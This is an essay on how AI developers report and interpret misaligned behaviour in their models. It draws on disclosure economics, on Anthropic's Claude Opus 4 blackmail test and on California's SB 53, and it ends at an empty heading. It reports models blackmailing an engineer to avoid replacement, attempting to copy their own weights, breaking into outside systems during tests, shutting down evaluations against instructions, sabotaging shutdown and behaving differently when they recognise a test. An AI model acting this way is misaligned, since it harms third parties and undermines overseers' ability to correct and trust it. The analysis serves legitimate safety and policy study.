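# How law, competition and reputation shape what AI developers say about misaligned behaviour in their models

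## Why reporting a behaviour and saying what it means are separate decisions

Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, test those models before release, monitor them in use and publish part of what they learn. Some of these publications now describe models that deceived people, cheated on tasks or broke into computer systems without permission. In the same publications, the developers usually also judge how much the behaviour matters, and they often conclude that it matters little. Laws, the threat of lawsuits, competition, investors and concern for reputation may all affect how a developer words that judgement. The evidence may affect it too, since some alarming behaviour really does matter little.

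Misaligned behaviour is conduct by an AI model that goes against what its developer or user intended. Researchers have narrower terms for the main varieties, and *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study that applies criminology to recent AI incidents, distinguishes several of them. Specification gaming meets an objective as written but defeats its purpose. Reward hacking exploits the signals that a developer uses to train or score the model. Deception produces false beliefs in someone else, and unauthorised action exceeds the model's permissions. All of these terms describe conduct, so a model that deletes files after being told to leave them alone has misbehaved, whatever internal process led to the deletion.

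The public learns most of what it knows about misaligned behaviour in AI models from two kinds of document. A system card is published with a model and reports the developer's tests, the model's risks and its safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated threshold, such as a certain level of hacking skill. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They add that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. The frameworks also differ considerably. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, xAI and Magic rely heavily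 on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other developers, while NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophic risks.

### The finding and its stated significance

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Rathod's (2026) summary of the card, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation job. The model shut down all similar evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

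A finding is the reported fact that a model did something, in a test or in use. Anyone with the logs can confirm it, but the logs alone do not settle what the episode implies about the danger of the model. The model might have had some aim of its own, or it might have pursued the researcher's aim and given too little weight to the limits around it. What the developer says a finding implies about risk is its stated significance. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a commentary on the card, Anthropic preferred the milder account of misbehaviour by Mythos Preview, that the model was not scheming but sometimes treated constraints as obstacles it could bend.

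Reporting a behaviour and saying what it means require different evidence. Lemieux and Abouzeid base their method on separating evidence that an AI agent acted from evidence about why it acted. They also warn that when a developer treats a departure from the rules as acceptable, this shows only the developer's attitude. The public, or the people whose systems the model acted on, may judge the same act differently.

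Because the decisions are separate, a developer can revise one without changing the other. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate document on the risks of Mythos Preview, is dated 7 April, and the company amended it three days later. The list of changes includes no new test results. Anthropic clarified that certain passages about risk covered only failures similar to those it had already identified in this model, not all future alignment risks, and that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Both corrections made the document more accurate by narrowing what readers could conclude from the same tests. They show how much of a risk document consists of claims about scope, which a few words can widen or narrow.

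### Seven reasons for calling a finding minor

Developers give a fairly small set of reasons when they describe misaligned behaviour as unimportant. Any of these reasons can be true, but each needs a particular kind of evidence to support it, which the developer may not have.

The most common reason for a mild reading is probably that the test was artificial. Testers often build a scenario in which a model has a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, and that scenario may never arise in ordinary use. Anthropic (2026) describes its own study from that summer as showing what researchers find when they look for serious misbehaviour under controlled conditions. The caveat is fair, but an artificial test can also make a model look better than it is, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models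 to distinguish tests from real use. To support the mild reading, a developer needs some evidence of how the model behaves in realistic conditions, or when it shows no sign of suspecting a test.

Developers also point out that the misbehaviour came from an earlier version of the model. Training produces many intermediate copies, and the one on sale may be better behaved than its predecessors. Anthropic said that the worst examples from Mythos Preview came from earlier versions and that the final version had improved substantially, though it conceded that it was not clear the underlying tendency had gone. Rathod notes a similar concession, that the final model still took reckless shortcuts in many settings where less was at stake. Unreleased versions can also cause harm. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes how an early checkpoint of Claude Opus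 4.6, a copy saved during development, broke into a third party's system in January 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation.

A third reason is that the behaviour was rare. Rathod writes that, for the final version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's automated monitoring found cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In July 2026 the company disclosed break-ins by its models during security tests. Willison (2026) quotes its count of three incidents involving six of 141,006 runs, or one run in 23,501.

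What a rate means depends on which runs are in the denominator. The 141,006 were runs in which, Anthropic said, Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did so or had a reason to use it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran a different kind of evaluation that July, with internet access deliberately switched on. In Lemieux and Abouzeid's account, agents built on one Anthropic and one OpenAI model took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 per cent. The tasks differed, so neither figure corrects the other, but a reader who saw only one would form a very different view of how rare such conduct is. Rates based on monitoring are also uncertain because they include only the cases that were detected. Even at a rate of one in a million, ten million transcripts would contain ten cover-ups.

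Sometimes the developer reports that it has fixed the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of August 2026, describes changes the company had made over the previous month in response to the break-ins. A repair is easy to announce but takes longer to test, and it may fix only part of the problem. Sealing a test environment stops a model from reaching the internet from that environment but doesn't change how the model behaves when it is online. Evidence that the problem is fixed would come from repeating the original test after the change, preferably along with tests that the developer did not use in designing the repair.

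A closely related explanation is that someone misconfigured the setup. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved the test environments of Irregular, an outside company that runs evaluations for Anthropic. Those environments should have been sealed off, and Lemieux and Abouzeid note that the testers had told the models they had no internet access. Misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but it explains less well why they carried on once they had. In its August post, Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. It later reported that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. An incident can involve both human error and misaligned behaviour, so proof of the error is not evidence against the misbehaviour.

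A sixth reason is that the model crossed no threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), a comparison of developers' commitments, quotes two relevant pledges. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its "ASL-2 Standard", one of its graded safety levels. Google DeepMind said that it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a "Critical Capability Level" and posed unmitigated material risk. Thresholds like these mostly track what a model can do. A model may repeatedly deceive its users without crossing any of them, so "no threshold crossed" can be accurate but give readers little information about the deception. Each developer also writes its own thresholds, so the same statement can mean different things in two companies' documents.

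Lastly, a developer can point out that rivals' models do the same thing. In its summer 2026 study, Anthropic ran the same simulations on models from six developers, including its own. Such comparisons are useful, and they protect a developer that publishes candidly from seeming worse than competitors that publish nothing. But they are weak evidence of low risk and may even suggest higher risk. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for how companies should report on models they use in-house, treats egregious misalignment in any developer's model as evidence that alignment is hard in general. Under the proposal, each developer would explain why it does not expect similar trouble in its own models, given that the theoretical causes are not specific to one company's training methods. The bar for including incidents would be deliberately low, so that readers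 see early warning signs as well as confirmed cases.

A developer understates a behaviour when it presents the behaviour as less significant than its own evidence warrants. A mild reading is not an understatement if that evidence supports it, even if the developer turns out to be wrong about the future. This standard does not require outsiders to have better information than the company, which they seldom do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the leading AI companies as holding the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks.

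Some documents make the test easier to apply by setting out their reasoning as a series of claims. The contents page of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 lists numbered claims with the support for each beneath it, and one heading is "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". A reader can accept the evidence and dispute the claim. Reviewers did something similar with an earlier pilot report, which Anthropic gave to METR and an internal review team along with unpublished evidence. Both endorsed the company's assessment of the level of risk but raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. A conclusion can thus be reasonable even when the published case for it is incomplete, and someone applying the test to published evidence alone will sometimes judge a developer more harshly than someone with full access would.

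### Why firms reveal facts

One reason a company might publish unflattering findings when no law requires it is that buyers may assume the worst if it stays quiet. Economists worked this out around 1980 for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether such a seller could profit by keeping quiet, even with no competitors. His example is a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, they know that the seller has counted them, and the seller may not lie. If he attaches no label, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples he could have written "at least three" and charged more. If he writes "at least six", they conclude that there are six, because with seven he would have said seven.

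A seller can always state his exact quality and collect the price that goes with it, so he will never accept less. If sellers of several qualities all made the same vague statement, buyers could not tell them apart and would pay them all one price, reflecting some average of the group. The best seller would then earn more by stating his exact quality, so he would leave the group. The average would fall, and the next best seller would leave for the same reason. Eventually only the worst seller would have nothing to gain from speaking, and buyers could infer his quality from his silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

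Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. Write *x* for the data, *r(x)* for the report that the salesman chooses, and E[quality | …] for the quality that a buyer expects given some information. The salesman could always have revealed everything, so his chosen report must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high:

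E[quality | *x*] ≤ E[quality | *r(x)*], for every possible *x*.

Averaged over all possible data, however, both sides equal the quality that a buyer expects before hearing anything. Since one side is never below the other and their averages are equal, the two sides must be equal everywhere. So the buyer can learn everything that matters to them from the report.

Applied to AI, the argument implies that developers will publish checkable results when customers, researchers and journalists expect them. If every other company reports how often its model lies in a standard test, people will assume the worst about a company that leaves the number out. No rule requiring disclosure is needed, as long as people notice the omission and are suspicious of it.

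The prediction depends on strong assumptions. Milgrom explicitly assumed that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know" and can take in everything reported. When he let the buyer absorb only some of the data, he found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items, up to the number the buyer can absorb. System cards are long and technical, and many readers will see only the summary or a press account. The prediction can also fail when disclosure has a cost. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises work from the early 1980s in which such a cost leads those with results below some cut-off to keep quiet.

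The most relevant failure for AI comes from Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which examines why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price without affecting its future earnings. In one of his models, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, the person who might disclose may have no evidence and, if so, cannot prove it. Someone with bad news can therefore pretend to know nothing.

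In Grossman's apple example, suppose that every number from zero to 100 is equally likely and that there is an even chance the seller never counted. A silent seller may then be ignorant, in which case the box holds 50 apples on average, or he may be hiding a poor count. Sellers disclose their count only if it is above about 41, and buyers value every unlabelled box at about 41 apples. If the chance that the seller never counted is only one in ten, the cut-off drops to about 24. Unravelling is complete only when buyers are certain that he counted.

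Outsiders often cannot tell whether an AI developer is hiding misbehaviour by its models or does not know about it. Anthropic began searching its past evaluations only after OpenAI's models had got into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The search found incidents going back to April 2026, and a wider one then found the case from January. By Anthropic's account, it had not reported the break-ins earlier because it did not know about them, but an outsider in June could not have known whether it was concealing them. A developer that never runs a given test can therefore honestly say that it has nothing to report.

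### Why judgements of risk are harder to police

Grossman's result concerns statements that anyone can check afterwards at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which he says nobody can easily verify, chiefly because it is not specific enough to test. The number of runs in which a model broke into a server is a matter of record, but "the risk from this behaviour is low" is closer to the doctor's claim because it doesn't specify how low the risk is, over what period, for whom, or compared with what.

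Claims about what a behaviour means are harder to check when they involve probabilities, because one outcome rarely shows whether an estimate was sound. If a developer puts the chance of serious harm at one in a hundred, the estimate may have been sound even if the harm happens, or reckless even if it does not. The harms that most concern people who study misalignment have mostly not happened yet, so there is no track record to compare the forecasts against.

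In Grossman's model, purely rational buyers ignore any claim the seller will not guarantee and assume the worst. By that logic, readers of system cards would ignore every unsupported assurance. But real readers often lack the training to draw their own conclusions from the raw findings, so the developer's summary is the part they can use. A developer can therefore mislead them through wording alone, even if every fact in the document is true. For the same reason, a rule against false facts is easier to write and enforce than one against slanted judgements, although California's SB 53, a transparency law for the largest developers that took effect in January 2026, also covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

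Grossman suggests another remedy for claims that nobody can verify. A carmaker cannot easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and that promise is cheap only for a maker of good cars. A threshold in a safety framework could make a developer's claims credible in a similar way if it bound the developer to a costly action when an observable event occurred. Much would depend on who decides whether the event has occurred and how freely the developer can rewrite the threshold.

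### Four ways of managing information about risk

Slanted wording is one of several ways a company can influence what outsiders believe. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall use the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort these methods into four types.

Information generation is influence over what research takes place and how. For example, a company that does not test for deception produces no findings about it. Information visibility concerns who sees the results, inside and outside the company, and is limited by unpublished assessments and confidentiality agreements. Perceived information credibility concerns how people interpret and trust the evidence, which a firm may influence by casting doubt on a damaging study. Information acknowledgement covers avoiding or limiting any recognition that a risk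 exists.

The types fit the distinction between findings and their significance fairly well. Generation and visibility determine which findings the public gets, while credibility and acknowledgement determine how the public interprets them. An understated system card would fall under the second pair. A company can do well on one type and badly on another. If it publishes a long list of embarrassing test results but plays them down in the surrounding text, it still does well on visibility.

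According to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), a paper on outside scrutiny of AI models, tobacco companies hid data showing that their products were harmful and made fraudulent safety claims for about fifty years. The paper predicts that AI developers will face similar incentives. There is also evidence, though less of it, that technology companies try to steer the tone of research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares how the tobacco and technology industries influence academics, cites a Reuters story, based on internal documents, that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research.

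The parallel with the tobacco companies has limits, because they hid findings, whereas several AI developers have published findings that no outsider would otherwise have learned. Ezell and Bucknall claim only that firms may have incentives to preclude, conceal or distort information about AI risks. Whether a given company acted on those incentives has to be judged on the evidence in each case. Their seven groups of remedies, which include whistleblower protection, changes in liability rules and compulsory experiments, address different problems. Compulsory experiments, for example, help produce findings but do little about how companies word them.

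### A worked example of the choice

Suppose a developer discovers misaligned behaviour in one of its models. It can stay silent, publish the finding with a mild interpretation, or publish it with a grave one. The numbers below are invented. They represent losses of money, reputation or both, and only their relative size matters.

A developer that stays silent about a behaviour loses nothing immediately. But if the probability that someone uncovers it later is, say, 0.3, and the resulting scandal would cause a loss of 100, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30.

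A mild report brings an immediate loss of 10 from critical press coverage and nervous customers. The behaviour also has a 0.1 probability of leading to real harm. If it does, there is a 0.2 probability that a court or regulator finds the report misleading, which adds a loss of 100. The expected total loss is 10 + (0.1 × 0.2 × 100) = 12.

A grave report costs the developer 40 immediately, because customers leave, investors worry and rivals with quieter documents pick up the business. It carries little risk of a finding that the developer misled anyone. But plaintiffs can use it to prove that the developer knew of the danger, as California uses OpenAI's own words in its lawsuit against the company. If harm follows, again with a probability of 0.1, that proof adds 50, so the expected cost is 40 + (0.1 × 50) = 45.

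On these figures, the mild report is clearly the better option for the developer. The calculation does not depend on whether the mild reading is true, so the result would be the same for a developer that fully believed it.

If the law treats misleading statements more severely, so that the probability of an adverse ruling after harm rises to 0.8 and the penalty to 500, the mild report costs 10 + (0.1 × 0.8 × 500) = 50. The grave report still costs 45 and silence 30, so silence is now the cheapest option. The rule, meant to improve candour, has led the developer to withhold the finding altogether. If the chance of exposure also rises from 0.3 to 0.5, for example because of whistleblowers or outside investigators with access to the logs, silence costs 50 and the grave report becomes the cheapest option.

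| Option | Starting figures | Stricter rule on misleading statements | Stricter rule and likelier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Mild report | 12 | 50 | 50 |
| Grave report | 45 | 45 | 45 |

A grave report is the least costly option only when silence and a mild report would both cost more than 45. Silence costs more than 45 when the chance of exposure is above 0.45. A mild report costs more than 45 when the probability of an adverse ruling multiplied by the penalty is above 350, and in the starting figures that product is 20. Raising the chance of exposure to 0.5 without changing the penalty is not enough, because the mild report would still cost 12.

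All of this assumes that the mild reading would lose in court four times out of five. Suppose instead that the behaviour really is minor and the developer's evidence shows it, so the chance of an adverse ruling is only 0.02. Under the stricter rule the mild report then costs 10 + (0.1 × 0.02 × 500) = 11, which is less than the cost of silence or the grave report, whichever chance of exposure applies. A severe penalty therefore doesn't discourage an accurate mild report as long as courts and regulators can tell it from an understated one. If they can't, and the chance of losing is 0.8 regardless of the evidence, a developer with a harmless finding has the same reason to hide it as a developer with a dangerous one.

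The example leaves out the rewards of candour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that companies with robust safety practices could reduce their exposure to lawsuits if information about those practices is public and independently verified, which would lower the 45 in the example. A reputation for honest reporting also benefits a company that expects to publish many more system cards. Grossman assumed that seller and buyer would never meet again, to make the case for concealment as strong as he could, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind deal with the same customers, researchers and regulators with every new model.

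## Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test: disclosure before any transparency law

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, no transparency law required it to publish its test results. SB 53 became law that September. Anthropic's own safety framework committed it to testing for weapons, hacking and autonomous capabilities. Its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, reported those tests and, for the first time, added a broad alignment assessment, which the company called a pilot. This assessment examined whether the model deceived people, hid its goals or undermined its developers' controls. Any reward or punishment for including it would have to come mostly from readers, customers and the press.

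### The test

In one set of tests, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) to tell the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

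The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs when the emails described the replacement as more capable but sharing its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values, but Anthropic did not say how much higher. Earlier Claude models also blackmailed the engineer in a noticeable share of runs, though less often.

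Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could improve its chances of survival only through blackmail. When it had other options, Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers. The three paragraphs on the test omit the number of runs and the text of the emails, so readers could not repeat the test or judge how strongly the wording pushed the model towards blackmail.

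### How Anthropic graded the result

Anthropic's summary of the assessment grouped the blackmail with the model's attempts to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic called these extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final version of the model, though more common than in earlier models. It added that the model nearly always acted openly and that the behaviour did not appear to reflect a tendency present in ordinary use.

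Anthropic then assessed the model as a whole. It found concerning behaviour along many dimensions but did not believe that these concerns "constitute a major new risk", on the grounds that the model had no coherent misaligned tendencies, generally preferred safe behaviour, and was poor at pursuing a misaligned aim on its own if one did arise. The company judged the model about as prone to misaligned actions as its predecessors, but conceded that its greater ability and more powerful tools might increase the risk somewhat. In a later report on the same model, Anthropic (2025) rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

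A rate of 84 per cent and the word "rare" can both be accurate, because the percentage counts runs within one contrived scenario and "rare" refers to all the situations that Anthropic tried. Readers have to notice that the denominators differ. The scenario was difficult to construct, but once Anthropic had built it, blackmail was easy to elicit.

Outside evidence gave the mild grade less support. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, to examine an early version of Opus 4. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying that version even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the system card. It attributed the result largely to the early version obeying harmful system prompts too readily, a fault that it traced partly to accidentally leaving out a training dataset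 and that it later fixed. It also noted that most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. But Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final version, and inferred from its own audits that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

Anthropic also found that when the system prompt told Opus 4 it had already copied itself out of the company's servers, the model generally carried on with the escape. Anthropic added a remedy so late in training that the behaviour was still largely present at release. The company did not consider this an immediate threat, because it believed its security would stop a real attempt and had found in tests that models generally avoid starting one. This is a reasonable argument that the risk was low, but it depends on the company's security and this model's limits, so it may not hold for a more capable model.

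### Headlines and a second study

Axios published *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) the day after the release. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* combined the 84 per cent figure with Apollo's finding on deception. Neither headline included Anthropic's own grade. Readers also had to separate the blackmail from a different grade that Anthropic announced at the same time, a "Level 3" on its four-point safety scale. Axios explained that this level largely concerned help with nuclear and biological weapons.

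*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes a backlash on social media. Some critics said the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Much of the anger was about another test, in which the model reported its users' wrongdoing to the authorities. Specialists responded more favourably. In *System Card*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2025) called Anthropic's cards "always worth a look" and noted that this one ran to 120 pages, nearly three times the length of its predecessor.

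In June 2025 Anthropic published a fuller study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which put 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI through similar scenarios (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). A short account by iAfrica, a news site, also reports some much lower blackmail rates. Anthropic left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because they misread the prompts and invented details, and tested them again in an adjusted version of the test.

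| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | main |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | main |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | main |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | main |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | main |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | main |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% | adjusted |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% | adjusted |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% | adjusted |

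Anthropic had changed the scenario, so the rise from 84 to 96 per cent for Opus 4 does not show that the model had got worse. In the later version, for example, the person having the affair was a company executive. The low rates are harder to interpret, because they might reflect either better training or the changed test, but they make it difficult to claim that every leading model behaves this way.

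Anthropic's researchers wrote that the consistency across providers pointed to "a more fundamental risk" from AI agents rather than a quirk of one company. A month earlier, the company had said that the concerns about Opus 4 did not amount to a major new risk. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model in its uses at the time, while the later one was about what agents might do with more autonomy and access. Still, the study moved attention from Claude to the whole industry, which helped Anthropic whether or not it intended this.

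Anthropic cautioned that the study had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, while real uses normally offer other options. In the most extreme scenario, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the models did so when they faced both replacement and a conflict with his agenda. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived".

Caveats of this kind are easily lost as a story spreads. In February 2026 a clip circulated on social media of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, describing the company's research on blackmail and answering yes when asked whether Claude had been ready to kill. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that she had been speaking the year before at the Sydney Dialogue, a technology policy conference. A post on 11 February presented the clip as breaking news. Its opening line mentioned testing but not that the researchers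 had left the models almost no other choice.

In May 2026, a year after the release, Anthropic traced the behaviour to science fiction in the training data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). The company also described a fix, which was to teach the model the reasons for good conduct as well as the rules. If that is right, the blackmail was closer to imitation than to a drive for survival, which matters for choosing a remedy but would matter less to a person being blackmailed.

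### Would a deceptive model have produced the same card?

Headline writers treated the card as a confession. The writer who posts as nostalgebraist had nearly the opposite complaint, that the card's reassuring parts proved very little. Anthropic had tested many versions of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the released version is bound to pass, whether it is well behaved, has learned to behave only in situations like the tests, or recognises the tests and hides its aims.

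The argument is about how much a pass should change anyone's mind, which Bayes' rule makes precise:

odds of deception after a pass = odds before × P(pass | deceptive) ÷ P(pass | not deceptive)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is deceptive, and that an honest model passes the tests 95 per cent of the time. If a deceptive model would pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.2 per cent. If a deceptive model would pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 0.95 per cent, so the reader has learned almost nothing. Repeated training against the tests raises a deceptive model's pass rate towards an honest model's.

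Nostalgebraist pointed out that Apollo never assessed the released model, and that Anthropic checked whether Opus 4 recognised tests mainly by counting the transcripts in which it remarked, unprompted, on the artificial setting. Anthropic found 5 in 414, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic admitted that it lacked the data to say whether such remarks went with different behaviour in real use. Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Opus 4 was a hidden schemer, but said that little of this confidence came from the card. Nostalgebraist proposed tests that the developer runs only once, on the finished model, and an outside evaluation of that model.

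Members of the Anthropic team replied in public that the assessment was never meant as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. In their view, the argument for release rested mainly on Opus 4 not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. They had also relied less on fixed tests than on searching for inputs that made the model misbehave, although one of them conceded that this only postpones the problem. Another argued that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some stage of its development, and they had examined many stages. According to the card, if the model were making subtle attempts at self-preservation, the testers would expect to catch some moderately subtle ones, but in dozens of hours of review they saw only blatant ones.

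One member of the team said that they felt nervous and that the aim had been to let readers decide whether to feel the same. That sounds more worried than "not a major new risk", although both positions are consistent with the capability argument. The same person disclosed that Anthropic had not specifically tried to remove the blackmail behaviour before release, because it did not understand the cause and thought that training against that one scenario would be too narrow a fix. The card's passage on blackmail does not mention this.

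Nostalgebraist later tried more realistic versions of the scenario, in which a company was switching one product feature from Opus 4 to an OpenAI model. The model resorted to blackmail in about one run in 30, but it accepted the change without trying to subvert it in only about half the runs. When nostalgebraist deleted from one version an instruction to analyse what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals, ten runs showed no signs of self-preservation. The same deletion did not stop the blackmail in Anthropic's original scenario. These small, informal experiments support Anthropic's view that blackmail itself needed an unusual setup, but they also suggest that milder resistance did not need one, and that it could depend on a sentence a business might innocently write.

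On this evidence, Anthropic did not understate the danger from Opus 4 as it was in 2025, mainly because the capability argument was sound. Its narrower claim about ordinary use was less well supported, and the passage on blackmail gave readers little information to check it against.

### The reward for candour

The known harm to Anthropic was reputational. Goldman reports a backlash on social media and distrust among users, but no lost contracts. The headlines also had some benefit for the company. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" and to make the risk real to policymakers. A company with that aim has a reason to choose dramatic scenarios, which is a different distortion from playing findings down. Some critics regard alarming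 results as advertising.

Anthropic also gained from comparison with its rivals. In covering the launch, Fortune (2025) contrasted Anthropic's full safety report with the late or missing cards of Google and OpenAI. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model. Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and one governance expert called the card "meager". Before the launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at Anthropic, had told Goldman that the company wanted a "race to the top" in which its openness would put pressure on other laboratories.

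Goldman thought the backlash might instead teach rivals to say less, and the economics of disclosure helps explain why. Unravelling, in which sellers disclose one after another, requires buyers to assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. In May 2025 much of the public was instead alarmed by the company that had published its model's blackmail rate, and few people asked about the rates for other companies' models. OpenAI and Google did face criticism, but mostly from specialists. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Goldman quotes, said that only a small minority of people, including himself, need such documents.

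A reputation for candour can also make a company's later assurances easier to believe, whether or not those assurances are accurate. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* criticises Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for leading readers to expect much better behaviour than the author saw in practice. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has dismissed Anthropic's reputation as a "veneer of safety" that the company used for marketing.

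Outside testing put more direct pressure on the quieter companies than their own readers did. Anthropic's June study gave the public blackmail rates for models whose makers had published none. Days after OpenAI opened a web page to display its safety results, Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous capabilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. But outsiders can test only the models they can use, and they could not have examined the early version of Opus 4 that alarmed Apollo unless Anthropic had given them access. No law required Anthropic to publish Apollo's advice or to let Apollo test the version it went on to sell.

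## California's SB 53: what must be reported and which statements are punished

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain incidents to the state. It also bans misleading statements about that risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

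SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt, after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 prohibits no models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September, explains that the bill prescribes no standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the most serious risks. Since the law works almost entirely through what companies write, its effect depends heavily on how it treats their wording.

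### Who is covered

The law defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the default one in the EU AI Act. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the reporting duties apply only to large frontier developers.

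Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers meet the law's computing-power threshold, because the law does not require developers to publish how much they used. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. It omitted Anthropic, although Anthropic's letter supporting the bill described the measure as governing "frontier AI developers like Anthropic".

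The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that revenue was the wrong test because a small company could build a dangerous model, and they gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

### What counts as catastrophic

Nearly every duty depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

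- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Much misaligned behaviour falls outside this definition. Blackmailing one engineer is extortion, but it would not cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that cheated millions of customers out of a few hundred dollars each might cause that much damage, but probably not in a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI makes the same point about a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times. The early July 2025 version of the bill also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which might have covered both cases.

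### What developers must publish

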